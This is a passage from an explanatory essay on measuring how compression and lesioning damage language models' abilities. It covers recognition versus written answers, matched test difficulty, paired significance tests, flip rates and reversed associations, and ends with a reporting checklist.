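However, the shares overstate the damage because they count questions that pruning turned from right to wrong but ignore those it turned from wrong to right. In English, the score for written answers fell by only 1.1 points. If the intact model was right in both formats on half the English questions, the 12% of those that became recognition-only would alone lower the written score by 6 points. Other questions must then have gone from wrong to right, offsetting most of that loss.

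The researchers argue that pruning had lowered the answers' rank instead of erasing them. When a question became recognition-only, the first token of the right answer had a median rank of 3.5 among all possible next tokens. In eight of the nine languages, they point out, the median was at most 6, within the top 0.01% of a vocabulary of 151,936. But words from the passage are likely to rank well above random tokens anyway. Even on questions that the intact model had already got wrong, the median rank was 17, also about the top 0.01%. The contrast between 3.5 and 17 is more informative, though it isn't independent of the multiple-choice result, since an option's likelihood includes the probability of its first token.

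They also sampled ten answers from the pruned model for each of its 560 failures, and at least one was right for 30.2% of them. Some of these successes could be luck, so the intact model's own failures serve as a baseline. In a repeat with five random seeds, sampling recovered 31.4% of the pruned model's failures and 19.5% of the intact model's. If about 115 of the 560 failures were newly lost answers, as the average recognition-only share of 27% suggests, and the older failures were recovered at the intact model's rate, then sampling recovered roughly seven in ten of the newly lost answers. This is good evidence that the pruned model could still produce most of them.

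Showing the model one worked example had a similar effect. The gap between the intact and pruned models fell from 12.5 to 1.0 points in Arabic, from 14.0 to 3.5 in Russian and from 23.5 to 5.5 in Swahili, but only from 10.0 to 7.5 in Bengali. An example may help a model read, but it also shows how long an answer should be and how to word it. Much of the original loss may therefore have been a change in wording that the marking rule penalised.

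### One weakened ability tested in three formats

Pruning can demote questions to recognition-only even if writing an answer and recognising it depend on the same ability. Suppose each question has a single strength, meaning how well the model's reading of it supports the right answer, and that writing the answer takes more strength than picking it from a list of options. Pruning that lowers every strength a little will then push some questions below the threshold for writing but not below the threshold for picking. None of the questions the model could previously answer in writing will be lost in both formats.

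The paper's figures allow a rough test of this idea because they include a format of intermediate difficulty, in which the model sees the options but has to write its answer. The intact model scored 75.8% in this format. If strengths follow a normal distribution, a uniform loss of 0.23 standard deviations lowers the score for answers written without options from 46.9% to 37.8%. The same loss then predicts the declines in the other two formats.

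| Format | Intact score | Reported decline | Decline predicted by one uniform loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written answer | 46.9% | 0.21 | 0.19 (used to set the loss) |
| Written answer, options shown | 75.8% | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Multiple choice | 90.0% | 0.05 | 0.07 |

The prediction is close, given that it has only one adjustable number and the question sets differ slightly. The researchers interpret the same series of declines as evidence that pruning harms producing answers more than selecting them, but a single loss of ability fits the declines about equally well. When the options are similar, a single loss predicts a fall from 85.0% to about 80%. The pruned model scored 82.1%, so a modest advantage for multiple choice may remain.

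The sampling results fit a uniform loss less well. The share of questions with at least one right answer in ten samples fell only from 57.0% in the intact model to 56.3% in the pruned one, whereas a uniform loss would lower it to about 48%. Neither measured share is near a floor or ceiling. Pruning may have changed the order of the most likely answers without making the right one much less likely relative to the rest, which the researchers call demotion. It may also have spread the probabilities more evenly, so that ten samples covered a wider variety of answers. Sampling the intact model at a higher temperature would help distinguish these explanations.

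### Smaller models and repaired models

The pattern changed when the researchers tested Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion weights. In the smaller models, multiple-choice scores fell at least as much as scores on written answers. Only the 8B and 14B models clearly lost less on multiple choice. The researchers hypothesise that large models store information more redundantly, so pruning weakens it without removing it. Size doesn't fully explain the gap, because Phi-3-mini, which is smaller than Qwen3-8B, had a recognition-only share of 49.6%.

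This reversal means that pruned models don't always keep their multiple-choice ability. It also counts against the single-ability account, which predicts a larger above-chance decline in whichever format has the lower chance-corrected score, normally the written one. A floor effect might explain the reversal. If a weak model gets a good part of its written score by copying likely phrases from the passage, it will keep that part after pruning, and the decline will look small. Readers can't check this because the paper gives no raw scores for the smaller models. The paper also reports a multiple-choice loss of no more than 2% for the 8B and 14B models, which is hard to reconcile with the fall from 90.0% to 86.8% in the main experiment.

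Attempts to repair pruned models provide stronger evidence against a single ability. *ShortOPD* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) removed nine of the 36 layers of Qwen3-4B-Instruct and retrained the pruned model in different ways. Ordinary fine-tuning used existing answers to a set of prompts. In the paper's own method, the pruned model generated answers to the same prompts, and the intact model supplied its probabilities for each next token.

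| Model | Multiple choice, four tests | Written tasks, eight tests |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 76.7 | 75.2 |
| Pruned | 45.7 | 5.7 |
| Pruned, fine-tuned on existing answers | 74.9 | 21.2 |
| Pruned, trained on its own answers | 67.6 | 48.5 |

Each repaired model scores well above the other on one of the two averages. Rescaling can't remove this reversal, so the two averages can't both measure the same ability.

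Comparing multiple-choice and written scores still doesn't isolate the ability to produce answers, because the multiple-choice tests cover science, exam questions and commonsense, whereas the written ones include mathematics and programming. The retraining data also had a large effect on written scores. When Zhang and colleagues left programming prompts out of the retraining, the HumanEval score fell from 43.9% to 0.6%. Pruning also made the model repeat itself, a fault that only written tests expose. With nine layers removed, 84% of its outputs ended in a repeating loop, and a model that loops will fail a written test even if it has the knowledge to answer.

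With only four layers removed, the model could still produce many correct solutions when given more attempts. It solved 49.0% of GSM8K problems in one attempt and 91.2% in at least one of 64. Zhang and colleagues compare the second figure with the intact model's 88.1%, but the intact model had only one attempt. On HumanEval, 64 attempts raised the score only from 2.7% to 20.1%, against 75.0% for the intact model, so most of the lost solutions had not simply become less likely.

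The practical warning holds whatever the cause. Mistral with eight attention parts removed would pass an acceptance test based on MMLU, yet it answers a quarter fewer NQ-Open questions correctly than the full model. Anyone deploying a compressed model to write answers should measure its written answers, using the decoding settings and prompts that users will get.

These studies don't provide enough evidence for the claim about abilities. They document damaged arithmetic, looping text and answers that slip a few places down the ranking, but none reports a crossover like the one between the repaired models when the same questions are asked in both formats. Without such a crossover, recognising an answer and producing it may be an easier and a harder test of the same weakened ability.

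## Designing a comparison that floors and ceilings cannot explain

A crossover is strong evidence, but researchers are unlikely to find one by chance. They have to choose the tests and the damage so that a crossover could appear and a weaker result would still be informative. The steps below are in the order researchers would make those choices.

### Match the two tests on intact models

Patients with schizophrenia score lower than healthy people on almost every task, so psychologists looked for tasks on which patients did especially badly. Chapman and Chapman (1984), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, recall that the findings were contradictory and that they came to suspect the tests. A patient who is somewhat worse at everything shows the largest deficit on whichever task best separates strong performers from weak ones, regardless of what it measures. Scores on such a task are reliable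 and widely spread, usually because its questions are moderately difficult. Many published deficits turned out to be artefacts of this kind.

Suppose that, without measurement noise, healthy people's scores would have a standard deviation of 15 points on a memory test and 5 on a vocabulary test. An illness that lowers both abilities equally, by one standard deviation, would lower patients' scores by 15 points on the first test and 5 on the second. Dividing each drop by the standard deviation of the measured scores doesn't fully correct for this difference, because noise increases that standard deviation. If reliability is the share of the variance that isn't noise, the drop is 0.95 standard deviations on a test with a reliability of 0.9 and 0.71 on one with a reliability of 0.5.

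The Chapmans' remedy was to match the tasks on difficulty and reliability, using only healthy people. For language models, this means testing a panel of intact models on a large pool of questions for each ability, then choosing two sets whose scores have the same average, spread and reliability. Matching the sets on one intact model's score isn't enough. If that model scores 90% on two free-answer tests whose curves have steepnesses of 1 and 2, losing one unit of ability on each lowers its score to 77% on the first and 55% on the second. A panel would reveal the mismatch, because weaker intact models would also score much lower on the second test.

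Matching fails if the panel scores too high to show the lower part of the curve. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003), in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*, make this point about healthy people who rarely make an error, and suggest calibrating tests on a broad group of patients instead. A panel of language models should therefore include small, weak ones, but not the degraded models under study, because matching on those would remove the difference the experiment is meant to detect.

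No simple index measures how well a test separates its takers. In 1978 the Chapmans suggested using the variance that remains after removing noise. In the simulation in *Limitations of true score variance to measure discriminating power* (2010), this index explained only about 10% of the variance it was meant to predict. The choice of questions can also bias the result. If a researcher keeps only questions that the intact model answered correctly, some of those answers will be lucky guesses, and a degraded model can get those questions wrong without having lost any ability.

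Baron and Treiman (1980) warn in *Some problems in the study of differences in cognitive processes* that even well-matched tests leave other explanations open. One group may know the material better, or the impaired ability may be broader or narrower than the one the researcher names. For example, a pruned model that can no longer close brackets will fail a programming test even if it is no worse at designing programs.

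### Test several difficulties and several doses

Bates and colleagues describe two imaginary patients who have lost different amounts of the same mental resource, one 25% and the other 70%. On one task, performance falls in proportion to the loss. On another, it follows an S-shaped curve and hardly changes until about 30% of the resource is gone. The patient with the 25% loss does better on the S-shaped task than on the proportional one, and the patient with the 70% loss shows the opposite pattern. This looks like a double dissociation, although the patients differ only in how much they have lost.

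Researchers can damage a model in steps and plot its performance against the amount of damage, which doctors can't do with patients. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, did this to study aphasia, the loss of language that follows some brain injuries. They zeroed 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the weights in one weight matrix at a time, in five models with about one billion weights each. In a model with seven billion weights, removing a whole matrix from one layer caused no detectable symptoms, so they had to damage several layers at once. A short pilot helps to find levels of damage between no visible effect and total collapse. If the weights are chosen at random, each level needs several random draws.

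The questions can vary in difficulty too, as in the experiment on overwritten facts. *Windows to the soul* recommends a similar method for vision research on schizophrenia, plotting performance against a property of the image. For a pruned model, researchers could plot accuracy against the number of digits in a sum. If the curve shifts towards shorter sums, the model has probably become worse at arithmetic. If accuracy drops by the same share at every length, even for one-digit sums, unreadable answers are a more likely cause.

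The sideways shift also measures damage. If the intact model gets 75% of eight-digit sums right and the degraded model gets 75% of six-digit sums right, the shift is two digits. It stays two digits under any order-preserving rescaling of the score. But a shift of two digits in arithmetic can't be compared directly with a shift of ten overwritten facts in another task, and a harder version of a task may also test something extra, such as keeping track of a long calculation.

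### Match the overall damage

Removing the same number of weights can do very different amounts of damage, depending on which weights are removed. Cui, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment*, zeroed small sets of weights, some important for all languages and others mainly for English, Chinese or French. They then tested how well each model's internal activity predicted brain scans of people listening to a story. Zeroing the shared set raised the perplexity of Qwen2.5-7B from 6.75 to about 3.8 million, far above the roughly 150,000 of a model that gives every token the same probability. A model this badly damaged is likely to do poorly on any test, so its failure is weak evidence about what the shared weights do in particular. Comparing the three language-specific sets with each other is fairer,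 because zeroing them left the models largely working.

Roll and colleagues matched lesions, meaning targeted damage, by their effect instead of their size. They wanted to know whether damage to a layer's attention part causes different language problems from damage to its MLP part. Another language model checked each output for 21 symptoms, such as repetition or unclear meaning, and the rates of these symptoms formed the lesion's profile. To measure overall damage, they compared the intact model's next-token probabilities, p, with the lesioned model's, q:

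KL divergence = Σ p × ln(p/q)

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary and is zero when both models assign every token the same probability. If the intact model gives two tokens 70% and 30% and the lesioned model gives each 50%, the KL divergence is 0.08.

In two of the models, each of 96 MLP lesions was paired with the attention lesion in the same layer whose KL divergence was closest to its own. The median gap in KL divergence was about 5%, but the median distance between the paired symptom profiles was 28.3 percentage points. This distance is the square root of the summed squared differences in symptom rates. When the pairs were also matched on the change in the last layer's output, the median distance was 27.2 points.

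These distances are hard to interpret because each profile comes from only 20 prompts. Across all lesions, 43% of outputs were repetitive, 39% were off-topic and 14% had unclear meaning. Two unrelated samples of 20 outputs drawn at these rates would typically differ by about 25 points on those three symptoms alone. The real noise is probably smaller, since both lesions in a pair were tested on the same prompts. A fair baseline would be the distance between two attention lesions matched in the same way. The main analysis is less noisy because it averages over 360 combinations of model, layer and dose. The distance there was 3.7 points, or 3.2 after adjusting for the total number of symptoms, so the two kinds of damage seem to differ slightly.

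Roll and colleagues describe the matching as a limited check. It covered two models and measured the change in the next token, not in whole answers. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (2026) adds that KL divergence is very sensitive to probabilities near zero, which are common when a model is stored with very few bits.

### Two lesions that converged at low scores

In *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce two aphasias in language models. People with Broca's aphasia speak haltingly and ungrammatically but understand fairly well, while people with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. The researchers used OLMo, a dense model, and OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through 8 of the 64 small networks, called experts, in each layer. They trained the models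 on transcripts from each group, ranked the models' units by their contribution to that training, and overwrote the top 0.5% to 2% with random weights.

The intact models scored about 94 on a text version of a clinical aphasia test that runs from 0 to 100. In the dense model, the curves for the two lesions soon converged at low scores. In OLMoE, the Wernicke lesion lowered the score faster than the Broca lesion, and the gap widened at the highest dose. Wang and colleagues concluded that dense models spread language functions over overlapping units, while mixture-of-experts models keep them more separate.

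A floor effect alone could produce the convergence. Any two curves that fall to a test's lowest possible score will meet there, even if the lesions destroyed different abilities. Convergence is informative only if the curves also coincide well above that floor.

The gap in OLMoE is also hard to interpret, because a total score measures overall severity. The Wernicke lesion may have hit experts that the model uses more often. Two lesions with opposite profiles could have the same total, so separate scores for speech, comprehension, repetition and naming would be more useful. Wang and colleagues have better evidence of overlap in the dense model, and it doesn't depend on low scores. The units linked to the two aphasias had very similar importance across a set of grammar tests.

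### Give both versions the same questions

Researchers often test a skill only on tasks that a model can do under normal conditions. If they select these tasks separately for each version of the model, they may score the versions on different tasks. *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs* (Hu, 2026) examines whether quantized models recover when a software tool fails temporarily. Each model first attempted 20 order-management tasks without tool failures. Hu then made tools fail only in the tasks that the model had completed. With one terse prompt, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave these results.

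| Tasks counted | 8-bit | 4-bit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each version's own tasks (19 and 10) | 82.5% | 100% | 4-bit ahead by 17.5 points |
| The nine tasks that both completed | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| All 20, with unqualified tasks counted as failures | 78.3% | 50.0% | 8-bit ahead by 28.3 points |

The 4-bit version's lead came entirely from the choice of tasks. The 8-bit version had qualified for ten more tasks, presumably harder ones, and recovered on them only about 67% of the time. Both versions recovered every time on the shared tasks, so that comparison is at the ceiling, and the zero in the second row doesn't show that they recover equally well. Comparing the versions only on shared tasks removes the bias from task choice, but those tasks tend to be easy because the weaker version has to pass them too.

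Someone choosing a model to deploy needs the result for all 20 tasks, but even that result depended on the scoring rule. Hu's software accepted an arithmetic expression such as 200.0 * 0.5 where the prompt asked for a number. Of the 8-bit version's 38 successful recoveries, 30 depended on this leniency, compared with 3 of the 4-bit version's 20. When the answer format was strictly enforced, the 8-bit version went from leading by 28.3 points to trailing by 15. Changing the prompt also changed which version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did better on the same ten tasks. The 4-bit version led by 50 points with one prompt, and the 8-bit version led by 35 with another.

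### Set the smallest detectable decline in advance

Using the same questions also allows a paired test, which is much more sensitive than treating the two scores as separate samples. Suppose that quantization turns 40 of 1,000 answers from right to wrong and 20 from wrong to right, so the score falls from 70% to 68%. If quantization had done no harm, each of the 60 changed answers would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability that at least 40 would go from right to wrong would be about 0.7%. In a test that treated the scores as separate samples, the probability of a fall at least this large would be about 17%.

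This is the exact one-sided form of McNemar's test. Kübler and colleagues used it on a version of Llama-3.1-8B whose attention calculations ran at lower precision. A fall of only 0.79 points across several benchmarks had a p-value of 0.000017.

Zhuang, Li and Fan (2026), in *Pre-Registering the Detectable Effect*, give a formula for planning such a test. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real decline, the smallest detectable decline is at most

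(1.96 + 0.84) × √(r/m)

where m is the number of questions and r is the share on which exactly one of the two versions is right. If r is 10%, the result is 8.9 points with 100 questions and 4.0 with 500. If r is 5%, 500 questions can detect 2.8 points. Detecting a one-point decline with r at 10% would take about 7,850 questions.

In their pilot, Zhuang and colleagues compared four models with their 4-bit versions on 500 questions from each of four benchmarks. All 16 differences were smaller than 4.0 points. The largest, 3.2 points, would be detectable if r were 5%, but the researchers hadn't kept the individual answers needed to calculate r. Rewording the MMLU prompt changed accuracy by 2 to 10 points, so the wording also has to be fixed in advance.

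The formula doesn't account for floors and ceilings. Two intact models in the pilot scored 25.8% and 27.4% on ARC-Easy, where guessing scores about 25%. Adding more such questions could not reveal much lost knowledge in those models. A researcher should choose m only after estimating how far each test's score is likely to fall, given the intact model's score, as in the earlier table for easy benchmarks.

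To show that one ability declined more than another, a study has to test the difference between the two declines. Finding that one decline is significant and the other is not isn't enough. With 1,000 questions per test and r at 10%, each test can detect a 2.8-point decline, but the difference between two declines has to reach about 4.0 points to be detectable.

### Count the answers that change

Accuracy can stay level while many individual answers change, because gains offset losses. The flip rate is the share of answers that go from right to wrong plus the share that go from wrong to right, whereas the change in accuracy is the difference between the two (*Calibrate the Decisions That Change the Future*, 2026). *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a finding by Dutta and colleagues that quantization flipped 5% to 13.6% of answers while accuracy fell by less than 2%.

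A high flip rate shows that the model has changed, but not that it has lost an ability. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites earlier evidence that 4-bit storage mostly lowers confidence on questions the model was already unsure about. A benchmark with many such questions will show many flips even after slight damage. The rate is also misleading near the floor. On a four-option test, two models that guess independently differ in correctness on 37.5% of the questions, though neither has any ability to lose. A useful baseline is the flip rate caused by a harmless change, such as a small rewording of the prompt.

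Counting flips can also miss damage. In *BEFORE THE FLIP*, Saha, Dipta and colleagues (2026) quantized a model that answers yes/no questions about images, and only 265 of 9,000 answers flipped. But the scores behind the answers had shifted towards those the model gives when an average image replaces the real one. Recording the margins reveals such a shift.

### Look for a reversal

The best evidence that damage affects two abilities differently comes from comparing two kinds of damage on a test of each ability. Suppose removing two different blocks of layers gives these scores.

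| Model | Arithmetic | Knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80% | 75% |
| Without block 1 | 45% | 68% |
| Without block 2 | 62% | 54% |

Removing block 1 hurts arithmetic more than removing block 2 does (a score of 45 against 62), but removing block 2 hurts knowledge more (54 against 68). This reversal remains under any order-preserving rescaling of either test's scores, so it holds even if each test relates ability to score by its own unknown curve. The interactions discussed earlier, by contrast, can be removed by rescaling.

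Now suppose both scores depend on a single resource, and having more of it never lowers either score. The arithmetic scores would mean the model has more of the resource left without block 2 than without block 1, and the knowledge scores would mean the opposite. Both can't be true, so a single resource can't explain the table.

*Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* (Dunn and Kirsner, 1988) showed that a single process can produce ordinary single and double dissociations, as it did in the two imaginary patients. It proposed looking for a stricter pattern, the reversed association, in which two scores rise together between some conditions and move in opposite directions between others. The table contains this pattern, because both scores are higher in the intact model than in either degraded one, but one score rises as the other falls between the two degraded models. Kadlec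 and van Rooij confirm that a reversed association is enough to infer at least two processes.

State-trace analysis extends this reasoning to many conditions. The researcher plots one score against the other, with a point for each type and dose of damage. If a single resource determines both scores, then apart from noise, all the points lie on one curve that never turns downwards. According to *Evidence for a multidimensional account of cognitive and affective theory of mind*, many dissociations that psychologists had taken as evidence for separate processes disappear under this analysis.

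Testing several doses makes a reversal easier to find, because it shows up only when the two kinds of damage are similar in overall severity. For example, removing only part of block 2 might leave scores of 74% and 70%, both higher than the scores without block 1, so no reversal would appear.

Each half of a reversal is a difference between two degraded models on the same questions, so McNemar's test applies to each half, and both differences must be significant. Searching many comparisons will produce some false reversals by chance. A model with 32 layers, for example, has 496 pairs of layers to compare. Juola and Plunkett (2022), in *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, describe a network with a single mechanism that produced apparent double dissociations, which they attribute to the extremes of ordinary random variation. Anyone who finds a reversal by searching should confirm it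 on new questions.

*State-trace analysis meets personality measurement* points out that the scores may also break the rule that more of the resource never lowers a score. A bias towards one answer, which can shift BoolQ scores greatly, could create one half of a reversal, so researchers should correct for it first.

A reversal doesn't prove that the model has separate modules for the two abilities. Suppose the model has two resources. Losing a unit of the first lowers arithmetic by two units and knowledge by one, and losing a unit of the second lowers arithmetic by one and knowledge by two. If one method damaged the first resource and another damaged the second, the comparison would show a reversal, although both abilities depend on both resources. Roll and colleagues cite work from 1993 in which graded damage to a small network produced crossed deficits without separate modules. *Multiple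 latent variables but functionally dependent output mappings* explains that several resources that always change together still produce a single line, so a single line doesn't prove that the model has only one resource.

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) comes close to showing a reversal. Disabling the neurons that mattered most for a language task lowered performance on other language tasks by 20.4% and on tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. Disabling neurons for physical reasoning led to wrong conclusions in well-formed sentences, but this result comes from reading the outputs. Scores for both kinds of damage on both kinds of task would be much stronger evidence of a reversal.

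Each ability also needs more than one test. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) looked for lesions that made a model's answers resemble a particular type of aphasia, using one task about Cinderella and another about a sandwich. Of 18 lesions, only one produced the intended type on both tasks. A reversal between one arithmetic benchmark and one knowledge benchmark may likewise depend more on those two benchmarks than on the abilities they test.

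### Reporting checklist

A published comparison should include:

- the number of questions and options in each test, its measured chance level and its highest attainable score;
- the models used to match the tests, with their average and spread on each;
- raw scores for the intact model and for every type and dose of damage;
- a measure of overall damage that comes from neither test, such as loss on ordinary text;
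- the rule for choosing questions, the exact prompt and the rule for accepting an answer;
- the number of answers that went from right to wrong and from wrong to right;
- the smallest detectable decline, fixed before testing;
- for any reversal, the number of pairs searched and the result on new questions.
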